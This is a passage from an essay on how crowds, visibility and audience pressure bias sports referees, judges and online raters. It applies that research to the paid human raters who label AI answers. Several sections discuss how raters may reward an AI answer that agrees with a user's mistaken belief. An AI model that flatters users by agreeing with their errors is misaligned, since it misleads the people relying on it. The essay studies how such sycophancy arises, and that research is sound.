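The studies reach different conclusions about the cause partly because they measured the crowd's effect differently. Garicano and colleagues compared matches with different attendances, but Békés and colleagues argue that attendance partly reflects which club is playing at home. In their own data, the home team, the league, the season and the popularity of the visitors explain 75% of the variation in how full a stadium is. A referee who favours Real Madrid because it is powerful would therefore appear to favour it because its stadium is large. Matches in empty stadiums help separate these explanations, because Real Madrid remains powerful without its crowd.

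This does not explain why the Spanish bias was more than eight times as large. Békés and colleagues applied the earlier study's statistical model to their own matches and still got a figure close to 13 seconds, so the method isn't responsible. They suggest that Spanish referees may have had less oversight in the 1990s. Crowds may have swayed those referees, and closer monitoring may later have removed most of the effect, leaving a smaller bias with a different cause. There were no closed-doors matches in those two seasons to test this.

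Better pay may also have reduced the bias. *Favoritism and Referee Bias in European Soccer* (Buraimo, Simmons and Maciaszczyk, 2012) cites Rickman and Witt's finding that a stoppage-time bias in England disappeared once referees received annual salaries. However, Békés and colleagues describe their later results as fairly stable across all five leagues, including England, so either the bias came back or the earlier study was too small to detect what remained.

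A study of 62,923 matches in eight European leagues between 1998 and 2022 used matches in empty stadiums to estimate the crowd's effect. It found that crowds led referees to favour strong home teams more than weak ones. The crowd and the club's standing may therefore both matter, with a crowd swaying referees more when it supports a club they already respect. Weak teams' results still depended more on the crowd, probably because strong teams would have won many of their matches anyway.

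### How close the crowd is and whom it supports

Some stadiums have a running track between the stands and the pitch, which keeps spectators further from the referee. Dohmen estimated a bias of almost a minute in German stadiums without a track, but only about ten seconds in those with one. This looks like strong evidence that closer crowds have more influence.

The figures are misleading, though, because Dohmen's model also allowed the bias to change with attendance, so the figures apply to an empty stadium. For a stadium 80% full with 30,000 spectators, the model gives a bias of about 24 seconds without a track and 30 seconds with one. Dohmen acknowledges in a footnote that the difference between the two types of stadium disappears when the model leaves out the terms that link bias to attendance.

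Dohmen's evidence on penalties is better. A penalty is a free shot from close range and usually produces a goal. Specialists at the company that kept the league's statistics reviewed these decisions on video, an independent check that most football studies lack. They judged that 65% of the penalties awarded to home teams were correct, compared with 73% of those awarded to visitors. Referees also failed to give visitors 36% of the penalties they deserved, compared with 30% for home teams. Penalties awarded in stadiums without a running track were about 10% less likely to be correct.

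Stadiums with and without tracks belong to different clubs, so this comparison could still reflect other differences between the clubs. Békés and colleagues point out that none of Germany's top teams had a track during the period they studied. Buraimo and colleagues describe an earlier study that followed the same clubs as their stadiums changed. It found that German home teams received fewer cards after their clubs removed a track or moved to a stadium without one. This drop is harder to attribute to a club's reputation, although a new stadium can also bring larger crowds and more money.

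Buraimo and colleagues then studied 1,520 Spanish league matches minute by minute, adjusting for the score and for cards already shown. Referees were more likely to book home players, and less likely to book visitors, in stadiums with a track. But they found no effect on yellow cards in 500 matches from the Champions League, a European competition that appoints referees from neutral countries. The Psychologist describes another analysis, by Picazo-Tadeo and colleagues, in which a track made no difference, so the evidence for distance is mixed.

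The evidence about visiting supporters is no clearer. Dohmen had no count of them, so he used the distance between the two teams' cities as a proxy, since fans attend more away matches when the journey is short. The bias was about 24 seconds when the cities were more than 150 kilometres apart and close to zero when they were nearer. This fits the idea that visiting fans offset the home crowd's influence. However, the estimated bias in favour of the home team rose to about 49 seconds when a nearby visiting team was also especially popular, and so presumably brought the most supporters. Only 199 matches involved nearby teams, and both estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

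Argentina provides a more direct test. After a death in June 2013, the authorities banned visiting supporters from matches in the top division, so every spectator supported the home team. *Visitors Out!* (Fioravanti, Delbianco and Tohmé, 2023) compared 3,769 matches with both sets of fans and 3,389 with home fans only. If a more one-sided crowd helps the home team, home advantage should have grown, but it didn't change significantly. The five teams with the strongest home records did better for about two years, but this effect was weak.

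When the pandemic kept home supporters out as well, home advantage fell by about half a goal per match, and the average home team began to lose. This estimate comes from only 103 matches, but it suggests that having home fans matters more than keeping visiting fans out. Fioravanti and colleagues measured goals and wins, so they could have missed a change in refereeing that was too small to affect the score.

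### Crowd size in England and in American college basketball

Boyko, Boyko and Boyko (2007) analysed 5,244 English Premier League matches played between 1992 and 2006 in *Referee bias contributes to home advantage in English Premiership football*. After they adjusted for how many goals each team usually scored and conceded, home advantage was 0.086 goals larger for every additional 10,000 spectators. Home teams also received fewer yellow cards in front of larger crowds.

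To find out whether referees were responsible, they compared the 50 referees with one another. They reasoned that if crowds influence referees, some referees will be more susceptible than others, and home advantage will depend on who is in charge. Home advantage did vary between referees, but for goals this result depended on one referee whose matches unusually favoured home teams. Without him, the differences in goals could have been chance, but the differences in yellow cards and penalties remained.

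This shows that referees vary in how much they favour home teams, but not that crowds cause the variation. Boyko and colleagues tried to test whether some referees reacted more strongly to large crowds, but their data could not separate this from a constant preference for the home team. Their crowd-size result is also open to Békés and colleagues' objection, because the most powerful clubs draw the biggest crowds.

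If larger crowds do sway referees more, the effect may level off. *Effects of crowd size on referee decisions* examined the first yellow card in 857 matches from the FA Cup, an English knockout competition. Home teams were less likely to receive it as crowds grew, but the effect weakened for the largest crowds. In Spain, Buraimo and colleagues found that larger crowds slightly increased the visitors' chance of a yellow card but did not change the home team's. In the Champions League, both teams received more yellow cards when crowds were larger, which looks more like rougher play than favouritism.

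The clearest evidence on crowd size comes from basketball. In *Home Sweet Home*, van Bommel, Bornn and colleagues (2019) took records of 141,640 men's and women's college games across three divisions and compared the quarter of games with the largest crowds to the quarter with the smallest. Teams that draw large crowds tend to be better, so the researchers matched the two groups on the difference in strength between the home and visiting teams.

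In the top men's division, the home team's advantage was greater by 0.87 fouls and 1.38 free throws per game when crowds were large. A free throw is an unopposed shot that a player usually gets after being fouled. The crowd made no significant difference to how accurately players took these shots, so it does not seem to have inspired the home players or unnerved the visitors, at least during free throws. Of the 14 statistics in the study, fouls and free throws varied most consistently with crowd size.

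What counts as a large crowd seems to depend on the setting. The threshold was 6,943 people in the top men's division and 300 in the lowest women's division, yet the shift in fouls was about the same, at 0.87 and 0.92. A few hundred people in a small gym may be as noticeable to a referee as several thousand in an arena. Alternatively, the better-attended games may have differed in some other way. Matching removed differences in strength between opponents but not differences in the host's prestige, and a well-known college could influence referees as a top football club might.

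van Bommel and colleagues also found signs of bias in scorekeepers, who record the statistics and work for the home team. Two statistics depend heavily on their judgment: assists, which credit a pass that leads to a basket, and blocks, which credit a defender for stopping a shot. Home teams recorded 15% more assists and 19% more blocks than visitors, while their advantage in the other statistics ranged from 1% to 8%. Some of this could be better play. But unlike fouls, assists and blocks did not rise consistently with attendance, so if scorekeepers are biased, the bias seems to come from their connection with the home team rather than from the crowd.

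### Judging fouls with the sound on and off

An experiment can change the crowd noise and keep everything else the same. Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002), in *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*, showed 40 qualified English referees 47 incidents from a match between Liverpool, the home team, and Leicester City. Twenty-two referees, chosen at random, heard the crowd, and the other 18 watched in silence. The film paused after each incident, before showing the real referee's decision, and the referees marked the incident as a foul by the home team, a foul by the visitors, no foul or uncertain.

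Referees who heard the crowd called an average of 12.5 fouls against Liverpool, compared with 14.8 in the silent group, a reduction of 15.5%. The noise made no significant difference to fouls against Leicester, but it did make referees less certain. The effect of noise was similar for new and long-serving referees.

Both groups watched the same tackles, so a change in the players' behaviour can't explain the difference. But the study was small and covered only one match, and the difference in fouls called against Liverpool only just reached statistical significance. The group with sound made decisions closer to the real match referee's, but that doesn't show they were more accurate, because he had heard the crowd too. *Influence of crowd noise on soccer refereeing consistency in soccer* (Balmer, Nevill and colleagues, 2007) also found that noise shifted the balance of decisions toward the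 home team.

Unkelbach and Memmert (2010), in *Crowd noise as a cue in referee decisions*, argue that referees treat noise as information. Spectators usually shout louder at a bad foul than at a mild one, so the volume helps a referee judge a foul's severity. But a home crowd reacts more loudly when its own players are fouled, which biases the cue. Unkelbach and Memmert supported this explanation with a database of real matches and an experiment. Human Kinetics (2010), which published the research, summarises the result as a reaction to a cue rather than prejudice, with offences seeming worse when the crowd was louder.

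A similar effect occurs without a crowd. Lex and colleagues (2014) showed experienced referees clips of real matches with or without the cries of the player who might have been fouled. The cries did not affect whether referees called a foul, but referees gave more yellow cards for the fouls they called when they had heard the player cry out. Picazo-Tadeo and colleagues found the same pattern in real matches, where the crowd seemed to affect the punishment but not the decision to call a foul. They suggest that referees call fouls almost automatically but have time to take in the noise while deciding on a card.

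### What each explanation predicts

These studies offer at least three explanations for referee bias. Referees may use noise as evidence about the foul. They may want the crowd's approval or fear its anger. Or they may defer to a powerful club. These explanations predict different effects when the crowd or the host changes.

| Explanation | Decisions affected | In an empty stadium | With a powerful host |
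|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is a cue | Mainly fouls and cards, where noise carries information | Bias in these decisions falls | No extra bias unless its crowd is louder |
| Approval or fear of anger | Any decision the crowd cares about, including stoppage time | All bias falls | No extra bias unless its crowd is more intimidating |
| Deference to the host | Any decision the club cares about | Bias remains | Bias is greater |

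The cue explanation could account for an apparent conflict in the evidence. When stadiums emptied, the gap in yellow cards narrowed, but the bias in stoppage time hardly changed. Referees can use a roar after a tackle to help judge that tackle, but it gives them very little information about how many seconds the teams have lost to substitutions. If noise works as a cue, removing it should affect cards much more than stoppage time. Deference to the host could explain the remaining bias in stoppage time.

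Békés and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that changes in cards partly reflect changes in how players behave, but this can't account for the laboratory results.

Some of the results fit fear of the crowd's anger better. In the Liverpool experiment, referees who heard a home crowd became less certain and called fewer fouls against the home team, as people might if they wanted to avoid an unpopular decision. They did not call more fouls against the visitors, which we would expect if loud noise made a foul seem worse. Nevill and colleagues consider both explanations possible. The crowd was only a recording and could not react to the referees' decisions, so any fear must have been a habit from real matches.

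The desire for approval does not easily explain the stoppage-time results, unless referees also care about people watching at home. Deference to the host explains why top clubs receive more stoppage time, but not why a recording of a crowd changes decisions in a laboratory, where there is no host to defer to. No single explanation fits all the results, and more than one could be correct.

### Raters who hear no crowd

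A rater comparing two answers can often see what the user believes, though there is no crowd to hear. Of the three explanations, the cue explanation applies most easily to raters because it doesn't require the audience to be present, powerful or aware of the decision.

Suppose a user confidently gives the wrong date for a battle, and the rater doesn't know the right one. The rater may take the user's confidence as evidence that the date is right and prefer the answer that agrees. This would often be a sensible guess, since much of what users say about a subject they know is true. But when the user is wrong, it leads the rater to reward sycophancy, just as crowd noise is a useful cue on average but leads referees to make some wrong calls. The prompt is also one-sided, like a home crowd, because it usually contains only the user's view.

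Here the rater picks up the user's false belief from the prompt, whereas in the self-agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe, the rater already shares it. This also differs from kindness, since the rater is trying to be accurate. If this explanation is right, a belief should have more influence when the user states it more confidently and when the rater finds it harder to check. Whether the user will ever see the rating should make no difference.

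Fear of anger is less plausible for paid raters, because the user cannot identify them or reply to them. The fear could persist as a habit, since people learn in everyday conversation that contradicting someone can be unpleasant. It may have persisted in the same way for referees listening to a recording.

Paid raters could defer to their client as referees might defer to a powerful host. But this would lead them to favour the user's belief only if they thought the client wanted the model to agree with users. If the client made it clear that accuracy came first, the same deference could lead raters to favour accuracy over agreement.

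The referee studies can't show which of these processes, if any, occurs in raters. The closest equivalent to turning off the sound would be to show raters the same pairs of answers with and without the user's stated belief. If raters use the belief as a cue to which answer is right, hiding it should reduce their preference for the agreeing answer most when they don't know the truth. If they prefer that answer out of kindness, hiding the belief should also reduce the preference when they know the user is wrong.

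## Do people judge differently when their scores can be seen?

Matches played without spectators can't show what happens when only the visibility of a decision changes, because television viewers still see the referee's decisions and the league still reviews them. Better evidence comes from experiments, and from sports and websites that changed their rules, in which people keep doing the same judging job while the audience for their scores changes.

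### Accountability and the audience's views

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it in 1999. Hall (2015) notes that accountability had reduced some biases and increased others.

Lerner and Tetlock argue that people conform to an audience whose views they know, because agreeing is an easy way to win approval, but may think more critically when they don't know those views. People are most likely to think critically when the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask about their judgments, and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning rather than a particular result.

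Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s showed that people judge better when they expect to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. For example, people who judge a legal case usually give too much weight to the evidence they read first, but when they expected to explain their verdict to such a person, this bias disappeared and they remembered the evidence better.

The timing of accountability also matters. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* describes a third response, bolstering, in which people who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it. Requiring raters to explain a label after they submit it may therefore improve the explanation without improving the label.

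Researchers distinguish between process accountability, in which people explain how they reached a judgment, and outcome accountability, in which only the result counts. Many researchers doubt that outcome accountability improves judgment. Most sports judges and online raters give a score without explaining it, so their situation is closer to outcome accountability.

If Lerner and Tetlock are right, the effect of making a score visible should depend on what the people watching want and how much the judges know about what they want.

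### Judges who see their colleagues' scores

In some sports, judges learn the rest of the panel's scores between performances, a practice called open feedback. In *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*, Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006) found that open feedback makes judges conform, and a later experiment found the same effect in gymnastics.

In the gymnastics experiment, researchers also tried to find out why. They randomly divided 23 certified Flemish judges into panels of up to five and showed them the same 30 vaults on video. For the first 15 vaults, some panels received open feedback and others did not. For the last 15, some panels lost the feedback and others gained it.

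Scores varied less within the panels that had feedback, as the theory predicts. But the conformity continued after the feedback stopped. If judges had conformed only because they feared standing out, they should have gone back to their own standards once their colleagues could no longer see their scores. The researchers concluded that judges had been unsure of the right score and had used their colleagues' scores to help judge it.

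The theory correctly predicts that judges will conform, but it attributes this to a wish for approval, when the judges seem to have been trying to get the score right. Unkelbach and Memmert give a similar explanation for referees who react to crowd noise.

With so few judges, each combination of conditions can have included only one or two panels, so a single panel's habits could have affected the result. Closer agreement also doesn't mean that the scores were worse. Two judges may rank the vaults identically while one scores higher overall, and feedback would help them use the scale the same way. The study would have needed an independent measure of each vault's quality to show whether the panel had become more or less accurate.

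Judo has a different kind of feedback. The referee announces a score first, and two lower-status judges must publicly correct it if they disagree. *Judges in judo conform to the referee* describes an experiment that varied whether 20 certified judges had this feedback, and they conformed to the referee when they had it. This fits the theory well, because the judges knew a more senior person's view before they had to state their own. But they may have conformed because they trusted the referee's judgment, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

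### Skating judges who avoid being outliers

Judges can also conform without seeing the other scores first. In figure skating, officials later assess judges partly by how closely their scores match the rest of the panel's. Lee (2004) argues in *Extreme Sports Evaluation* that this gives judges a reason to avoid unusual scores, even ones they believe are right.

In *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation* (2008), Lee followed individual judges from one score to the next at the World Championships between 2001 and 2003 and found that they adjusted their scores to reach a certain level of agreement with the panel. The spread of scores also depended on how officials assessed the judges, which is hard to explain if judges were only reporting what they saw.

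Suppose a famous skater performs badly. Each judge thinks the performance deserves 5.2 out of 6 but expects the others to give about 5.6 because of the skater's reputation. If they all compromise at 5.4, they will agree on a score that none of them thinks is right. An official who looks only at agreement would rate this panel highly.

Shared errors like this one reduce the value of having several judges. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent judges:

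n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If nine judges' errors have a correlation of 0.25, their average score is only as precise as that of three judges with unrelated errors. Lee estimated that agreement among skating judges reduced the information in their scores by at least 14%. If information means the precision of the average, a correlation of just 0.02 among nine judges would cause a loss of that size. An official could hardly notice such a weak correlation by looking at the scores.

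The officials measure accuracy by agreement, so judges try to guess what their colleagues will say. Lerner and Tetlock's theory doesn't easily explain this either. It might predict more careful judging, because the officials presumably want accurate scores and judges don't know in advance what the panel will decide. But an audience that wants accuracy can produce conformity if it has no independent way to recognise an accurate score.

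Judges may also respond differently to rewards and punishments. *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which people have a reason to conform when an audience might punish them and a reason to differ when it might reward them. A skating judge risks a reprimand for an outlying score and has little to gain from being the only one to notice a mistake, so in this model the safest choice is to score close to the rest of the panel.

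### Hiding which judge gave which score

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French figure skating judge said her federation had pressured her to vote for the Russian pair, a claim she later withdrew. The International Skating Union (ISU), which runs the sport, responded by hiding which judge had given which mark and choosing at random which judges' marks would count. Judges who agreed to trade votes could no longer prove that they had voted as promised, which should have made such deals harder to enforce.

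The economist Eric Zitzewitz tested whether the reform worked by measuring how much skaters benefited from having a judge from their own country on the panel. This benefit includes the judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge won through deals with other judges. The benefit grew slightly after the reform.

Anonymity should have reduced bias by preventing judges from checking that a colleague had kept a bargain, but it also stopped journalists, fans and rival teams from identifying a biased judge, which should have increased bias. The small rise in bias suggests that losing outside scrutiny mattered at least as much as disrupting deals. But the ISU changed other parts of its judging system in the same period, so anonymity may not be the whole explanation.

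Judges may also have favoured skaters from their own country because they were fond of them or knew their style of skating better. Hiding the scores would not reduce bias from these causes.

Visible scores don't eliminate national bias either. In ski jumping, five judges award style points, and the public can see each judge's marks. The University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) reports that having a compatriot on the jury is worth at least 0.3 style points, enough to change almost 20% of final rankings. According to Braeunig (2025), the official rules of several judged sports explicitly acknowledge national bias.

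Ski jumping and figure skating differ in who controls judges' careers. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* reports that national skating federations choose the judges who go to the Olympics. Officials told its reporters that a federation can replace a judge whose scores it dislikes. The ISU replied that it monitors judging closely and can penalise judges who overmark skaters. In ski jumping, a central body selects the judges. An earlier comparison of the two sports found that biased judges were less likely to be chosen for the Olympics in ski jumping but more likely to be chosen in figure skating.

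This is good evidence for the part of the theory about known wishes. In both sports, judges' records affect their careers, but the central selectors in ski jumping seem to want fairness, while the national federations in skating seem to want good scores for their own skaters. Ski jumping judges partly compensated for their colleagues' national bias, while skating judges appeared to trade votes and form blocs.

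### Baseball umpires and electronic monitoring

Baseball can be used to test how people judge when their audience can check their judgments against something other than colleagues' opinions. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind the plate decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an area defined by the rules. The umpire calls a strike if it did, which helps the pitcher, and a ball if it didn't, which helps the batter.

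Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011), in *Strike Three*, studied whether umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. Some major-league ballparks had QuesTec, a computerised camera system the league used to check umpires' calls. Umpires worked in parks with and without it, so Parsons and colleagues could compare their calls under both conditions. According to a summary from SMU, the university where Sulaeman worked, they adjusted for the inning, the pitch count, the score and whether the pitcher was on the home team.

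In parks without cameras, umpires called strikes more often for pitchers who shared their race or ethnicity, whether the pitchers were white, Hispanic or black. This bias appeared mainly where umpires faced little scrutiny. The University of Texas at Austin's *Batter Out* (2007), which describes an early version of the research, reports that the bias was also weaker at well-attended games and when the next call could end the batter's turn (at three balls or two strikes).

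Umpires monitored by cameras knew that the league wanted correct calls and could measure them, so the league was likely to detect any bias. This matches Lerner and Tetlock's claim about audiences that care about accuracy. Although the umpires knew what the league wanted, it had no preferred call for any given pitch, so they could please it only by getting the call right.

The result for attendance is more surprising, because some studies of football and college basketball find that larger crowds increase referee bias. A home crowd wants its team to win, but it has no shared preference about whether the umpire should favour pitchers of the umpire's own race, and a larger crowd may make any bad call more embarrassing. A larger crowd could therefore reduce racial bias while strengthening bias towards the home team.

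Later researchers have questioned whether the racial bias existed. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, examined the early version closely and was not convinced that the bias was widespread. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes two further studies, covering the 1997–2008 and 1989–2010 seasons. The result can change with the data, the years, the statistical model and how researchers classify players' race. If umpires had no racial bias, the cameras cannot have reduced it, so the umpire evidence is weaker support for monitoring than it first appears.

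Parsons and colleagues found that pitchers who expected an unfavourable umpire threw more pitches that left little room for interpretation, such as fastballs over the middle of the plate. Umpires would call most of these correctly, so the overall figures would understate the bias. But such pitches are easier to hit, so the pitchers would still be worse off.

### When the person being rated can see the score

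Sports judges rarely have to work with the athletes they score. But on many websites, buyers and sellers rate each other after a transaction, and someone who gets a bad score may lose future business.

In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate their work. Average scores had risen sharply over the years, until many were at or near the maximum. Part of the rise came from better experiences, but Filippas and colleagues attribute at least 35% to 45% of it to employers giving higher scores for work of the same quality.

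The marketplace then added a second, private rating, and employers were candid in it. When the site made this feedback public, those scores began to rise as well. This is better evidence about visibility than a comparison between two websites, because the change affected an existing rating system.

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise as a feedback loop. If most freelancers average 4.5 stars, an employer who gives 4 stars for decent work makes that freelancer look worse than average, so a considerate employer gives 5. As more employers do this, the average rises and even 4.5 begins to look bad. *Reputation inflation* (2022), the published version of the research, attributes the pressure to raters' desire not to harm the person they are rating.

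This fits the theory's prediction about known wishes, since every freelancer wants a high score. But the employers may not have been seeking anyone's approval. An employer who will never hire the freelancer again may still not want to damage their income. Visibility gives the score consequences, so it matters even to a rater who doesn't mind being identified.

Preference labels can't inflate in this way. A rater who compares two AI answers must choose one over the other, so the average answer always wins half of its comparisons. Generosity could still affect which answer wins, for example if the rater chooses the one that is kinder to the user. Thumbs-up ratings and scores out of five could inflate just as the freelancers' ratings did.

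Retaliation is a separate problem. On the rental site Airbnb, guests and hosts review each other. Before 2014, the site published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so the second reviewer could return a compliment or retaliate. In a large experiment described in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021), Airbnb hid both reviews in the treatment group until both people had written one. According to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, Airbnb also published a lone review two weeks after checkout, so neither person could keep a bad review hidden by not writing one.

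Under the new rule, average ratings fell, and people retaliated and returned favours less often. They also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious to read what the other person had written. The reviews still became public with the writers' names on them, so the experiment shows that the timing of visibility can matter even when others will eventually see the review.

The lower ratings don't prove that the reviews became more useful. Fradkin says in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the researchers detected no effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. He also describes another Airbnb experiment, in which guests who were offered an incentive wrote reviews that were more negative than ordinary ones but less closely related to the quality of the accommodation. Harsher ratings can easily be mistaken for more honest ones, and people could make the same mistake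 about raters who stop favouring agreeable AI answers.

### Being polite to a computer

All these audiences are people, who can have wishes and react to a score. When a teacher asks "How did I do?", a polite student usually gives a kinder answer than they would give a third party. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested whether people would also adjust a rating out of politeness to a computer.

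In the first of two experiments, 30 people completed a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance. Some answered questions on the same computer, some on an identical computer elsewhere, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it kinder ratings. In the second experiment, a computer with a recorded voice tutored people, tested them and then told them about its own performance.

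Accountability theory doesn't predict this result. The computer had no opinion of its users and no power over them, and the participants presumably knew that. Nass and his colleagues thought people were applying social habits without thinking. If they were right, some audience pressure could occur without a real audience, as long as the situation resembles one where people are normally polite.

The effect has limits. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage, appease or defer to an interviewer when they believed it was a human than when they believed it was a computer. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original politeness experiment and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as they would a person. People may have stopped being polite to desktop computers as the machines became familiar.

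Neither result settles what happens with AI assistants, which hold fluent conversations and can thank users or apologise to them. An assistant that asks for a rating at the end of a chat is like the computer that asked about its own performance. A contractor who reads the transcript in separate rating software is more like someone answering on paper. Researchers could test for politeness by asking people to rate the same conversation either inside the chat or on a separate page. If the ratings inside the chat were higher, people would be treating the assistant as an audience.

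### Different people see a rater's choices

Making scores visible can distort judgment or improve it, depending on who sees the scores, what those people want, and whether they can recognise an accurate judgment. Public skating scores made it possible both to enforce vote trades and to expose biased judges. In baseball, cameras let the league check umpires' calls and hold umpires accountable, whereas skating officials who wanted good judging could check only whether the judges agreed with each other.

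The same is true of AI raters. A company that checks a label against other raters' choices puts the rater in the position of Lee's skating judges. If the company instead checks the label against an expert-verified answer, the rater is more like an umpire in a monitored ballpark. The company can see the rater's choice in both cases, but only the second check rewards a rater who is right when everyone else is wrong.

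The second kind of check is often unavailable for advice and other questions without a verified answer. Hiding raters' identities from the client would make it harder for them to please the client, but it would also make careless or prejudiced rating harder to detect. It would not affect raters who favour the user out of sympathy or take the user's confidence as evidence. An experiment comparing "anonymous" with "identified" raters would therefore be hard to interpret unless it specified who the raters were anonymous to and what they thought that person wanted.

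## Who is watching the people who rate AI answers?

Paid raters often work for a data company that sells labels to an AI developer. The company's managers can check the raters' work, withhold their pay and end their contracts, so raters have to satisfy the company as well as its client.

### Working for an unnamed client

科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a worker, pseudonym Katya, who lost her job because of ChatGPT. Mercor, a training data supplier whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, then hired her. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and other workers later reviewed this material. Managers called the AI developer only "the client" and did not explain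 the project's purpose.

The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. Mercor then offered her work assessing a chatbot's conversations with real users, including how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. The first meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after the offer. She accepted because she had just lost one job without warning. Most of the workers in the article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

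People who rate AI answers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Some read real users' conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these chats can contain sensitive personal information. A rater may therefore feel sympathy for a user who doesn't know the rater exists.

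Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. These audits check whether a person did the work, not whether that person chose the answer the client likes.

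Labour groups describe similar insecurity among data workers more generally. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure, unpaid training and loss of access to work among the problems US data workers face. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), SOMO blames large technology companies for data workers' terms of employment.

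Workers in this position have a strong reason to please the client but may not know how. Someone rating an answer's tone, for example, may have to guess how much tone matters compared with accuracy. Raters may look for clues in the instructions, rejected work and what their colleagues do.

### How clients define a good label

Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) is the most detailed field research on such clues. Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people. Most interviewees worked for three online platforms in Venezuela or for an outsourcing company in Argentina, and others were managers or clients.

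One client told workers it valued their individual opinion, but warned in the same instructions that "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid." Miceli and Posada found that, in practice, a response counted as accurate if it matched the client's view. A German engineer who ordered such work told them that "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Managers in Argentina encouraged workers to think about what the client might want, and held meetings to make sure everyone on a project thought the same way.

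This can make workers give answers they disagree with. Gonzalo, a worker in Venezuela, had to label hateful posts on social media. He said that clients would not count a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. He also said that clients marked work as wrong when it departed from their own standard. Platform workers couldn't send clients feedback, so they couldn't dispute these decisions.

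A wrong guess about what the client wanted could lose a worker income they needed. Workers in Venezuela earned about $20 a week on average, and the platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12. Anyone banned before then lost the money. One worker with diabetes depended on this income to buy insulin. Workers shared tips in private groups and wrote guides in Spanish on understanding tasks, keeping accuracy scores high and avoiding bans. Such guides help people who struggle with English instructions, but they also spread one person's guess about the client to many others.

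Most of these tasks involved images, search results or content moderation. In one, which was close to preference labelling, workers chose the better of two lists of search suggestions. Miceli and Posada found many interviewees through workers' online groups, so their sample may not represent the whole workforce. Professionals who rate chatbots today can earn much more. Katya first came to Mercor through an advertisement for work paying at least $45 an hour. Higher pay may give raters more freedom to disagree, but it also means they lose more income if they lose the job.

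### Whose approval each check can win

Data companies use several kinds of check, and each gives the rater a different person to satisfy.

| Part of the job | Whose approval matters | Choice that wins it |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | The client | The answer that best fits the client's criteria |
| Test items with known answers | The person who wrote the official answers | The answer that person chose |
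| Comparison with other raters | The company, which treats colleagues' choices as the standard | The answer most colleagues will choose |
| Review by another worker | The reviewer | The answer the reviewer would accept |
| Pay and dismissal | The data company and its client | Any answer that passes the other checks |

These checks reward agreement with the user only if the guidelines, official answers or colleagues favour it. For example, a client who stresses a friendly tone may lead raters to prefer an answer that reassures a mistaken user.

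### Checking raters when no answer is officially correct

*How Humans Help LLMs* analyses how a company can check its raters when careful people legitimately disagree. In its model, a rater either compares the answers carefully or picks one at random. The company can't see how often the rater is careful, so it asks an expert to label some of the same comparisons and counts how often the rater and the expert agree.

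Suppose 90% of careful people, including experts, prefer answer A. A careful rater and an expert will agree 82% of the time (81% on A and 1% on B), while a rater who picks at random will agree with the expert 50% of the time. A dozen or so comparisons are usually enough to tell the careful rater from the random one. But if only 60% of careful people prefer A, the careful rater and the expert will agree just 52% of the time (36% on A and 16% on B), and telling the two raters apart would take thousands of comparisons.

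Real datasets contain both clear and close comparisons. For three of the four datasets in *How Humans Help LLMs*, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater to judge reliably how careful the rater is, even under very favourable assumptions. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company checks everyone weekly, the experts might as well do the rating themselves, but the company would then need a way to check the experts.

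The check also rewards raters for guessing the expert's opinion. In the 60% example, a rater who always chooses the popular answer agrees with the expert 60% of the time, while one who gives an honest opinion agrees 52% of the time. If every rater chose the popular answer, the labels would show unanimous support for an answer that 40% of careful people dislike. The model leaves out this possibility because its raters are either careful or careless and never try to please the person checking them.

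*How Humans Help LLMs* recommends giving raters some comparisons twice and checking whether they make the same choice. If careful raters repeat themselves 95% of the time, the company can easily distinguish them from raters who choose at random, who do so 50% of the time. The check works however much raters disagree with one another, and they gain nothing by guessing the expert's opinion. However, it can't detect audience pressure, because a rater who always favours the user, or whatever the client seems to like, will be perfectly consistent.

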